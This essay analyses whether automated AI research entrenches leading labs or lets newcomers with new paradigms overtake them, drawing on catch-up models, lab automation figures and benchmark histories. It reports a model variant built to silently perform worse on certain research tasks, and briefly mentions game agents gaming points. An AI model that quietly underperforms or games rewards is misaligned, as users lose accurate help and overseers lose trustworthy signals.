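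While a spurt lasts, it can greatly enlarge a lead. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could become large differences in capability and power. Ord (2026) makes a similar point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* about a rival a few months behind. A rival six months behind has about 71% of the leader's capability if capability doubles every year, but only 12.5% if it doubles every two months. Ord expects faster-than-exponential growth to end when capability nears some upper bound or when labs can no longer shorten the time from one generation of AI to the next.

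An automated incumbent threatens a newcomer most during the spurt, particularly if the newcomer works on the same paradigm. Afterwards, a rival in that paradigm can catch up, and a newcomer in a better one can overtake the incumbent. But by then the incumbent may have signed up customers, bought compute or acquired the newcomer.

### When both sides climb one ladder

Neither Burtsev nor Cunningham and colleagues model a second paradigm with its own ceiling. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) doesn't either, but it does have a rule for when a follower overtakes the leader. Gan studies whether two countries could keep an agreement to pause AI development. In his model, both countries advance along a single index of capability, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

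The follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds a per month, and each month it also picks up a fraction δ of the gap G between itself and the leader, because knowledge spreads. If the leader stops completely when the gap is G₀, the follower catches up after

(1/δ) ln(1 + δG₀/a)

months. Suppose that a is 1 point a month, δ is 0.1 and the gap is 40 points. The follower at first advances 5 points a month, so at that speed it would be 8 months behind. But it learns less from the leader as the gap closes, and catching up takes 16 months. This is the same effect that limits a lead in Krugman's trade model, seen from the follower's side.

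A leader that slows down without stopping may keep its lead for ever. If it advances at speed v, the gap moves towards

(v − a) / δ

The follower overtakes only if v is below a, meaning that the leader advances more slowly than the follower would through its own research alone. In the example, a leader that slows to 1.5 points a month never loses the lead, because the gap settles at 5 points. A leader that slows to 0.5 points a month loses the lead after 22 months, unless it finishes first.

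In Gan's main scenario, the leader can stay ahead with just 0.86% of its compute in capability research, instead of the usual 50%, because the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed and research speed rises with the square root of compute. Gan took the follower's six-month lag and twelve-month catch-up time from a published scenario and chose parameters to match them. His finding that spillovers supply 81% of the follower's initial progress therefore comes from those assumptions, not from measurement.

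The two-paradigm illustration gives almost the opposite result. Its automated incumbent starts 60 points ahead and improves at 100 points a year, while the newcomer improves at 90. The incumbent passes Gan's test on the first day but fails it after about nine days, when the approaching ceiling has slowed it below the newcomer's speed. On a single ladder, by contrast, leader and follower face the same difficulties and opportunities at each step, so a leader that can move faster stays in front.

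Once the incumbent enters the new paradigm, it is the follower and benefits from spillovers. If its own research were as fast as the newcomer's and it also picked up knowledge at Gan's rate of about 10.6% of the gap each month, it would halve the newcomer's lead roughly every six and a half months. But it would never overtake the newcomer unless its own research in the new paradigm were faster.

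## Whether automated research carries over to a new paradigm

In the two-paradigm illustration, an incumbent that entered the new paradigm late could catch up only if its AI researchers worked faster there than the newcomer did. The closest evidence on their relative speed shows how much language-model research AI now does and how well AI handles questions with no obvious method.

### How much research the labs have automated

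In September 2026 Anthropic published an index that rates its research tasks from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, where AI "leads," it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked at that level on 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. It worked at level 3 or above, which includes doing large parts of a task under close direction, on more than 90% of the work, but did not reach level 5 on any of it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records.

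The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. By August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work, but very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

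Both companies' figures are self-reported, and they measure how much work AI does more than how much it speeds up research. AI could lead a quarter of a lab's work and barely speed up its research if the remaining work determines how long the research takes.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the pace of progress during an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, which worked mainly as an assistant to human researchers. Staff who used the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. The two figures cover different periods, but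 the gap between them is a good reason not to treat staff's productivity estimates as a measure of how much faster progress has become.

METR's result is newer than the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, which suggested that AI progress was not yet accelerating on its own, and it casts some doubt on that conclusion. METR also saw no sign of a serious bottleneck ahead. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She thinks Anthropic has reached what its own policy calls dramatic acceleration, which means progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with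 AI as the plausible cause.

Outsiders can't check much of this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. So outsiders can't tell how much of the speed-up comes from general research skill and how much from techniques that work only on language models, which is what a newcomer with another paradigm would most like to know.

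### Skills that should carry over

A lot of what these agents do would be useful in any paradigm. They write code, start training runs, find out why a run crashed and analyse the results. OpenAI's agents have become good enough at fixing research infrastructure that one team stopped holding its help sessions. AI systems have also become better at reproducing the results of published papers by rerunning their code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that they scored about 20% on a benchmark of this task in 2024 and had saturated it fifteen months later.

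Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern made a more ambitious case for transfer in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (2018). They suggested that deep learning might be the "invention of a method of invention", a phrase Zvi Griliches had used for hybrid corn. Breeders had found a general technique for producing better corn, but they still had to develop suitable varieties for each region. If automated research works the same way, an incumbent could take its method into a new paradigm but would still have to redo much of the work. Cockburn and colleagues counted papers and patents and found learning methods spreading into many applied fields. This is evidence that AI is useful to many kinds of researcher, but it doesn't test whether one kind of AI can help invent another.

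How scientists use Claude gives a rough idea of which skills are general. *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic sorted 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026 by subject and task. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of research sessions in Claude and 48.1% in Claude Code, the version for programmers. Thinking up ideas and hypotheses accounted for only 4.2% and 2.1%, although researchers spend about 7.1% of their time on it. These figures don't measure how well Claude does each task, and some scientists may prefer to think up their own hypotheses.

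### Tools and judgement that fit the old paradigm

AI researcher Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* argues that an idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks did poorly for decades until researchers found that graphics chips, developed largely for video games, suited them well. Chipmakers have since specialised their products for the calculations that today's networks use. An idea that needs different calculations runs slowly on those chips, so it looks worse than it is.

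Agents that choose between ideas by running many quick experiments might be especially prone to this mistake. They have also learned from papers and code about existing methods, and a young paradigm has few papers, little code and perhaps no agreed test of success. Hooker was writing about human researchers, so extending her argument to agents is speculative. Unsuitable chips would also slow the newcomer, so they lower the new paradigm's chances of succeeding more than they lower the incumbent's advantage within it.

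Judgement about what to try next is harder to classify. Anthropic has compared the next step Claude would take in a research session with the one a person chose. Claude's step was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to a summary by gentic.news. Anthropic still thought people were better at choosing which problems matter and at recognising a dead end. The comparison comes from Anthropic's own research, so it is weak evidence of how Claude would choose in a field where nobody has much experience.

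### Two questions with no published answer

The most direct test of open-ended research by AI agents is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 a central question from each of two unpublished papers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other asked for a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike what it was trained on. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and rented chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's answers as they would conference submissions.

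The agents did all the engineering without help. For instance, when four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing directory and fixed it. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The research was much worse. The authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own first ideas, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them quickly. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, then argued that no such detector could exist and spent the rest of its time writing a paper about the failure. AI reviewers kept finding serious faults in the drafts,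 and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

An incumbent that hopes to use automated research to enter a new paradigm should worry about these failures. New methods often do badly at first, and researchers have to judge whether the method or the test was at fault. If they drop an idea after one weak result, they will drop most new paradigms.

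Neither question required a new paradigm, though. The model for tables is not a language model, so that question is closer to a test of transfer, and the agent scored lower on it. With only one paper of each kind, the difference is very weak evidence. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team were known to doubt that runaway self-improvement is imminent.

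They repeated the table question with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different agent program. It failed in much the same way, although it used real data where the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes to its data. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and METR's estimate of faster progress reflects models newer than either model they tested. The result describes mid-2026, and at the current pace much could change in six months.

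Agents do far better when a computer can score their work. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at improving small language models and at using weak models to train stronger ones. If frontier labs mostly need steady improvement on known measures, automation could greatly speed up progress in language models while agents remain poor at open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development consists of such steady improvement. There is less to measure at the start of a new paradigm, so the incumbent's agents would probably lose some of their advantage while the incumbent was deciding whether to enter.

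### Whether AI narrows the search

Automation could also make an incumbent less likely to look outside its paradigm. In a 2026 *Nature* study of 41.3 million natural science papers, Qianyue Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics studied shrank by 4.63% with the use of AI, apparently because scientists used it most where data were already plentiful. The contraction is fairly small, and scientists who take up AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways. The study also covers people who chose their own topics and used AI as a tool, mostly before agents existed, so it doesn't test what happens when agents choose the topics.

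Some experiments test the ideas of AI systems. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked a language model for 4,000 research ideas on a topic and found that only about 200 were distinct. Expert reviewers still rated the model's best ideas as more novel than ideas from human experts. In a 2025 follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out an idea proposed by a person or the model. Once reviewers could see the results, their scores fell much further for the model's ideas than for the human ones. The study is better evidence that novelty on paper is a poor guide to how an idea will turn out than it is of what current agents can do, because all the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models and the model is now two years old.

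Trying varied approaches seems to matter even for routine work. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Alexis Audran-Reiss and colleagues studied agents competing in 75 machine-learning contests. The better agents tended to consider more varied approaches, and performance fell when the researchers reduced that variety. But every contest had a fixed goal and a score, so an agent could do well by trying several known methods.

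In July 2025, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* reported that an automated AI system had found 106 model designs better than existing ones, after 1,773 experiments and 20,000 hours of chip time. All 106 used linear attention, which needs less computation than the mechanism a transformer normally uses to relate each word to the others. The system tested its designs on small models. The researchers had chosen both that family of designs and the measures of success, so the system was searching quickly within limits that people had already set.

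### A small team with a brain-like design

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks the speed of incumbents' agents may hardly matter. In his two *Foom & Doom* essays from June 2025, he argued that a small team could take a new paradigm from obscurity to superhuman AI before anyone else responded.

Byrnes argues that the human brain shows a more powerful kind of learning algorithm is possible. People can enter a domain that nobody has explored and work out how it operates, and he doubts language models will ever do this well enough to surpass people at everything. He also thinks the core of such an algorithm is fairly simple, so finding it takes insight more than a huge staff. Early versions would attract little notice, because language models already do most of what a weak AI could do for customers. By the time the new paradigm did something impressive, it would be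 close to surpassing people. Byrnes guesses that the remaining progress might take from zero to 30 person-years of research.

If so, everything depends on whether agents can do this research at all. A team of twelve would need two and a half years for 30 person-years of work. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time in August 2026. If each worked as well as a person and they could divide the job perfectly, they would finish in two hours. (This calculation and the others below are illustrations, not estimates. Real experiments take time, and agents can't divide them up so neatly.)

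One reply to Byrnes is that the leading labs' agents will find the new paradigm first. He disagrees, because he expects language models to help with the discovery as programming libraries and other earlier research tools did, but not to make it themselves. The tests by Kirgis and colleagues fit his view for now, since the agents they tested could do the programming but not the rethinking. But METR's evidence suggests that agents are improving quickly, and Byrnes's prediction has to hold until the new paradigm is discovered.

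In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, made a different objection to sudden jumps in general. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is already valuable, and investors and rivals will respond to it. Byrnes answers that language models have taken the market where the slightly worse version would have sold. This seems right for chatbots but less convincing for robots, where a brain-like system might find paying customers before it could rival a language model at anything else.

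The brain proves that a better algorithm exists, but not that people are close to finding it or that the last stage of development will be short. Modern neural networks are based on a few simple ideas, yet making them useful took years of engineering and enormous amounts of computing. If the work takes 30,000 person-years rather than Byrnes's 30, the incumbent has far more time in which its agents' speed could help it.

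### Whether newcomers can rent the same researchers

A newcomer doesn't have to build AI researchers, because the leading labs sell access to their models. The price is not a major obstacle. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of agent time a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. A startup with twelve researchers could match that for about $1.8 million a year. Matching the heaviest-using tenth of OpenAI's researchers, who each used more than $7,000 a day, would cost about $21 million a year, which some startups with a new paradigm could afford.

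The labs may not sell them everything, though. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 together with Claude Fable 5, a version for general use that limits what users can do. One of the limits covered research on frontier language models. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's documentation, which listed pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and chip design as examples of work on which Fable 5 would become less effective without telling the user. The documentation added that Anthropic's terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

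Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). It meant to keep out Chinese labs, but Western researchers complained most fiercely (Constantin, *Claude Fable 5 curbs*, 2026). Will Brown of Prime Intellect, an open-source startup, said it felt as if Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research (The Decoder, *Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic soon apologised and made the limit visible, but kept it (Engadget, *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*).

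Users who ask for help with training frontier language models now get the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. That model did all the engineering for Kirgis and colleagues but failed at the research. A restricted newcomer would therefore still get competent engineering help, though less than a lab with the newest models.

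Anthropic's wording may also not cover other paradigms, since it refers to language models. A startup building world models could argue that the limit doesn't apply to it, but it also needs distributed training infrastructure, and Anthropic's filters may not distinguish that work from work on language models. The ban on competing models is a greater risk. It may not matter while the startup is doing research, but it could once the startup sells something that Claude's customers might buy instead. A newcomer could avoid both restrictions by running an open-weight model, though that model would be somewhat less capable.

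The strongest models are not for sale. According to The Indian Express, the acceleration at Anthropic came from unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. Staff reported that the best of these gave them about twice the productivity gain they had reported from Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump.

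Anthropic is also guarding its methods. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that details of the speed-up might give others "a roadmap". Newcomers will therefore have to work out for themselves how to organise thousands of agents.

How much these restrictions help an incumbent depends on what its AI can do in the new paradigm. Suppose a project would take people ten weeks, six for engineering and four for choosing ideas and judging results. The incumbent's internal AI makes the engineering 12 times as fast. The AI that a newcomer can rent makes it six times as fast but doesn't help with judgement. The table shows how many times faster the incumbent would finish than the newcomer.

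| What the newcomer uses | If the incumbent's AI doesn't help with judgement in the new paradigm | If it halves the time for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff alone | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| The rented AI | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| The same AI as the incumbent | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If only engineering skill carries over, a newcomer that rents a public model is almost as fast as the incumbent. At 1.1 times the newcomer's speed, an incumbent that started a year late would need about ten years to catch up. If the incumbent's AI is also good at judging ideas in the new paradigm, and the incumbent keeps it private, the incumbent would need only one year.

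The table compares single projects, but a rich lab can run many at once. If nobody knows which of 20 approaches will work, an incumbent with enough chips can try them all while a startup tries one. That advantage comes from money as much as from automation, and it helps little if the lab's agents give up on the right approach after an afternoon.

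## How the lead has changed hands among AI labs

AI labs have come closest to leapfrogging with the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. Google led the field in 2017, when it invented the transformer, but OpenAI, a much smaller lab, was the first to build a popular product on it. The labs have overtaken each other many times since, nearly always with better versions of the same technology.

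### Why Google was late

Google's researchers first used the transformer to translate text, but OpenAI leapfrogged Google after building a language model on it in 2018. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google followed with its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023. The same month, OpenAI released GPT-4, which led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, according to Epoch AI.

Google began using a transformer called BERT in its search engine in 2019, and in 2021 it demonstrated a chatbot, LaMDA, which it did not release to the public. Google's experience with the technology sets it apart from the leaders in the models of Brezis and colleagues and of Jovanovic and Nyarko. In those models, a leader turns down a new technology because it would be a beginner with it.

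Lost expertise is a better explanation for DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014. DeepMind was famous for reinforcement learning, and its AlphaZero system taught itself to beat the strongest chess programs. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes Google before 2017 as "all-in" on reinforcement learning. That is too strong for the whole company, because other research teams at Google developed the transformer. But DeepMind's skill with reinforcement learning may have made it slower to take up a different method.

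Google's behaviour fits the replacement effect better. Search advertising earned Google about $162 billion in 2022, more than half of its parent company's revenue, and a chatbot that answers questions directly leaves less room for advertisements. Google used transformers to improve search but held back the chatbot that might have replaced it. Once ChatGPT was available, holding back no longer protected its search revenue, and Google released Bard within four months.

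Other motives could have produced the same behaviour. Google's managers told staff in late 2022 that the company had more to lose than a startup if its chatbot made things up. They may also have doubted that people wanted a chatbot, and OpenAI itself launched ChatGPT as a research preview. Nobody has separated these motives as Igami did for disk drives, so the explanation that Google was protecting its revenue is plausible but not established. Google's search advertising revenue grew to about $198 billion in 2024, when it was already offering its own chatbot, so if it did fear for that revenue, it had little reason to at first.

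Google merged its two main AI research groups in April 2023 and released its first Gemini models that December. On Epoch AI's scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place in March 2025, two years after GPT-4's release, and Gemini 3 Pro regained first place for Google in November. OpenAI retook the lead after about three weeks both times.

In the 1993 trade model, a country that loses the lead needs another breakthrough to get it back. Google didn't need one, because it still had its chips, its data and many people who understood transformers. Its recovery is the best evidence so far that a rich lab can recover from being leapfrogged, although a lab that had not invented the new technology, as Google had, might take longer. The recovery may not last. The publication Transformer now ranks Google a distant third and says recent departures may keep it there.

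### OpenAI's head start in reasoning models

By 2024 OpenAI was the incumbent, and this time it moved first. In September it released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model. Epoch AI's scores show the size of the advance and how long others took to match it.

| Model | Lab | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 130.0 |
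| o1-preview | OpenAI | September 2024 | 135.9 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (no reasoning training) | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 133.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 139.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 141.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 2025 | 144.9 |

The top score rose by about 4 points in the fifteen months before June 2024 and by almost 13 in the six months after. DeepSeek's R1 passed the score of OpenAI's o1-preview 130 days after the preview's release, but was still 3 points below the full o1. R1 scored nearly 7 points more than V3, the DeepSeek model it was built on.

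DeepSeek was therefore catching up within a paradigm. The episode resembles the case in Jovanovic and Nyarko's model in which most experience carries over to the new technology. In that case, the expert switches first and keeps its lead for a while, but the lead shrinks quickly. OpenAI led for a little over six months before Google passed it.

Benchmarks may make followers look closer to the leader than they are. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They are more impressed by two Chinese models from 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which they think can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

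### Seventeen new leaders in 28 months

Epoch AI counts 17 models that took first place on its index between February 2024 and June 2026. They stayed there for a median of about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days.

These figures overstate how often a lab loses the lead, because a lab often replaces its own model at the top, as OpenAI did when o1 succeeded o1-mini. By the scores in Epoch AI's table, OpenAI led from September 2024 to June 2026, except for two spells totaling about six weeks when Google did. Globaia, a website that charts the same index, counts 12 changes of lead between labs since GPT-4, over a period that runs past June 2026.

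Some changes in the lead are too small to mean much. Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score, even one well within the margin of error, and past scores shift slightly when it adds new benchmarks and models. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, but in Epoch AI's table GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3 points.

The lead can even change constantly between labs that are equally good. Suppose four labs each improve by 16 points a year and release a model every six months, and that their releases are evenly spaced. Each new model scores 8 points more than the same lab's last one and 2 points more than the current leader. First place changes hands every six and a half weeks, although no lab has gained on any other. (This calculation and the others in this section are illustrations, not estimates.)

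### How far behind the followers are

The gap between the leaders and the next group of labs has been more stable than the order at the top. Many of the followers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can run the models. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months, or 8 points on the index, behind the best model of any kind, according to Epoch AI. The four-month figure counts an open-weight model as having caught up when its score is not significantly lower than the older model's. If its score must be strictly higher, the lag is six months.

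Both figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and the leading labs don't always release their best models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months and an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The later estimate covers only one skill, so the two don't show that the overall lag has grown.

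Epoch AI reports that every model to lead the index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In May 2026 Amodei estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese lab Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Both claims can be true, since a model can match its rivals on general benchmarks and still trail them in hacking.

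The followers have kept this close with far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. The equation from Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much such a follower must learn from others. The top score rose by about 1.4 points a month between June 2024 and April 2026. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would manage about 0.45 points a month alone, and the gap would widen by almost 12 points a year. For the gap to stay at 8 points, the follower has to pick up about

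(1.4 − 0.45) / 8 = 12%

of it every month, close to the 10.6% that Gan assumed. The follower could do this by reading published research, hiring people from the leading labs, or training its model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. The figure would be lower if followers use their compute more efficiently than leaders do. It still suggests that spillovers within the language-model paradigm are large, and in Krugman's model large spillovers keep any lead small.

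### Whether developers improve most where they trail

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) tests for catching up in finer detail, using ratings from LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, with separate ratings for categories such as coding, maths and creative writing.

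They studied 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers replaced its best model. For each of eight categories, they compared the gap between the old model and its best rival with the improvement that the new model brought:

improvement = β × gap + constants + error

The constants account for each developer's usual strength in a category and for the category's overall progress each quarter. The estimate of β is 0.48 (standard error 0.117), so a developer that trailed by 10 more points in a category improved by about 4.8 points more there.

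Regression to the mean could produce this pattern without any catching up. If an old model's rating is too low by chance, both its gap and the next model's improvement look too large. Raman and colleagues tested for this by splitting 116,257 votes at random into two halves and rating the same models separately on each. Any "improvement" from one half to the other had to be noise, and it produced a β of only about 0.10. A formula based on the published margins of error gave 0.14. Noise in the ratings therefore can't explain most of the 0.48.

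These tests don't rule out regression to the mean in the models themselves. A model may really be weak at maths because its developer made a poor choice in training, and the next model may simply return to that developer's usual standard. A further regression in the same paper suggests that this happened. If developers were closing half of the gap to their rivals, the new rating should depend on the old rating and the best rival's rating about equally:

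new = 0.52 × old + 0.48 × rival + constants

What Raman and colleagues found was closer to

new = 0.36 × old − 0.08 × rival + constants

A stronger rival did not predict a better next model. The standard error on the rival's coefficient is 0.116, so the estimate is indistinguishable from zero and well below 0.48. Raman and colleagues accept that developers mainly improve where they are weak. The method somewhat exaggerates this effect because it compares each model with the developer's own average over about nine releases, and in so short a series a below-average model is usually followed by a better one.

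The 0.48 is therefore weak evidence that competition makes developers catch up. The same data are more direct evidence that the field has become crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the top model's lead over the tenth fell by 53%, and its lead over the fiftieth fell by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. At a difference of 100 points, voters prefer the stronger model about 64% of the time. Use has also become less concentrated. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many labs' models, the effective number of developers rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. This measure gives more weight to developers with larger shares.

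### Changing places without changing paradigm

The leader changes every few weeks, but only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google seem to have led Epoch AI's index since 2023. All three had worked on language models for years, so the frequent changes don't mean that a newcomer could easily take the lead. They show that a lead in experience gives a lab little protection against rivals with similar experience, but not how well it would protect the lab against a technology to which little of that experience transfers.

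Rapid competition within the old paradigm may make leapfrogging harder. In the model of Brezis and colleagues, a follower adopts a new technology only if the technology's starting productivity is not too far below the leader's productivity with the old one. The top score on the index rose by 31 points between June 2024 and April 2026, so a new kind of AI that only matched the best language model of June 2024 would be far behind the best one of April 2026.

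Close competition also affects incumbents' incentives, because a lab that expects to regain the lead with its next model has less need for the long shots that attract laggards. But Axios reports that customers are moving to open-weight models that can cost up to 50 times less for routine work. If this reduces incumbents' profits, the replacement effect will weaken, and they should be quicker to adopt a new paradigm.

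Crowding probably encourages new labs to try something other than an ordinary language model, since they would otherwise face dozens of competitors, several of which give their models away.

### The startups' results so far

Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that *The Economist* counted 29 research startups, often called neolabs, that had been founded over two years and had raised $23 billion between them. That sum is about two and a half times what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. Fewer than 35% of the startups had released anything commercial, and only slightly more than half had published code.

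Three of the best-funded startups are taking very different approaches. AMI Labs is building on a method that LeCun developed when he worked at Meta, called the joint embedding predictive architecture. Such a system compresses what it observes into an abstract description and predicts how that description will change, so it can ignore irrelevant detail, such as the exact appearance of every leaf on a tree. A second system is meant to act, learn from the consequences and plan ahead. The best evidence for the method is that a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 followed commands to move objects it had never seen before.

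Ineffable Intelligence is the company of David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning until 2026. He wants an AI to learn entirely from its own experience, without human data, as AlphaZero learned chess. AlphaZero's way of learning might also work for proteins, even though its knowledge of chess would not help there. Most work, unlike chess, has no clear winner, which makes the approach harder to apply. In an early OpenAI experiment, according to Transformer, agents in a boat-racing game ignored the finish and circled to collect points.

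Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in June 2024, has said little about its method. Sutskever thinks 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling and that AI has now returned to an age of research. His company says its only product is a safe superintelligence, so it has no interim versions to sell or test.

By December 2026, none of the three had publicly shown a system that outperformed the leading labs' models at work that customers pay for. The table lists some other newcomers. The funding figures and most of the results come from Transformer and Singh.

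| Startup | Approach | Reported funding | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | World models that predict abstract states | Over $1 billion | No plans for revenue when it raised the money |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Reinforcement learning without human data | Over $1 billion | No product |
| Safe Superintelligence | Undisclosed | $8 billion | No product |
| World Labs | World models of three-dimensional space | $1 billion in 2026 | Generates interactive video that looks right but doesn't follow real physics |
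| Odyssey | World models | $310 million in its latest round | Its chief executive compares current world models to GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019 |
| Unreasonable Labs | Language models combined with symbolic rules | $13.5 million in its latest round | Says its system designed an unusual material |
| Thinking Machines | Language models and tools for adapting them | $2 billion | Sells a tool called Tinker and has released its own models |

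Two of these results can be partly compared with the incumbents' work. Unreasonable Labs says its system proposed a strong, flexible and light sheet structured like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's journalists gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8 and got a similar design, though they admit they are not qualified to judge it. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 on an index run by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, and no model that uses as few parameters at a time scored higher. Inkling 2 Mini is a looped transformer, which passes its data through the same layers several times, so the clearest measured success among these newcomers is a variation on the established design.

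AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence raised their money only in 2026, so it is too early to count their lack of results as failure. In the leapfrogging models, a new technology looks poor at first. GPT-2 also had little practical use, and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four years later. But a startup can't learn from customers until it has a product.

### The incumbents' own experiments

The leading labs are pursuing other paradigms alongside the startups. Early in 2025 Google DeepMind announced plans for very large models that simulate the world. Its Genie 3 turns a written description into a scene that an AI agent can explore, though only for a few minutes and with simple actions such as walking and jumping. World Labs, a newcomer, considers its own video generator and Genie 3 limited in the same way, because both reproduce what a viewer would see without the underlying physics, which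 would put the two companies roughly level.

Microsoft is working on models that create video-game environments as people play. Meta hired Tim Brooks, who had led DeepMind's project and before that worked on OpenAI's video model, Sora. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot he had helped build. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 in a deal that brought him back, but OpenAI has since hired him to study new architectures.

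The incumbents may also have an advantage in data. World models learn best from first-person video of ordinary tasks, which is much scarcer than text, and some startups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. Google's parent company owns Waymo, whose driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles. Much of the data they have recorded may be useful only for driving, but few startups have data about the physical world on that scale.

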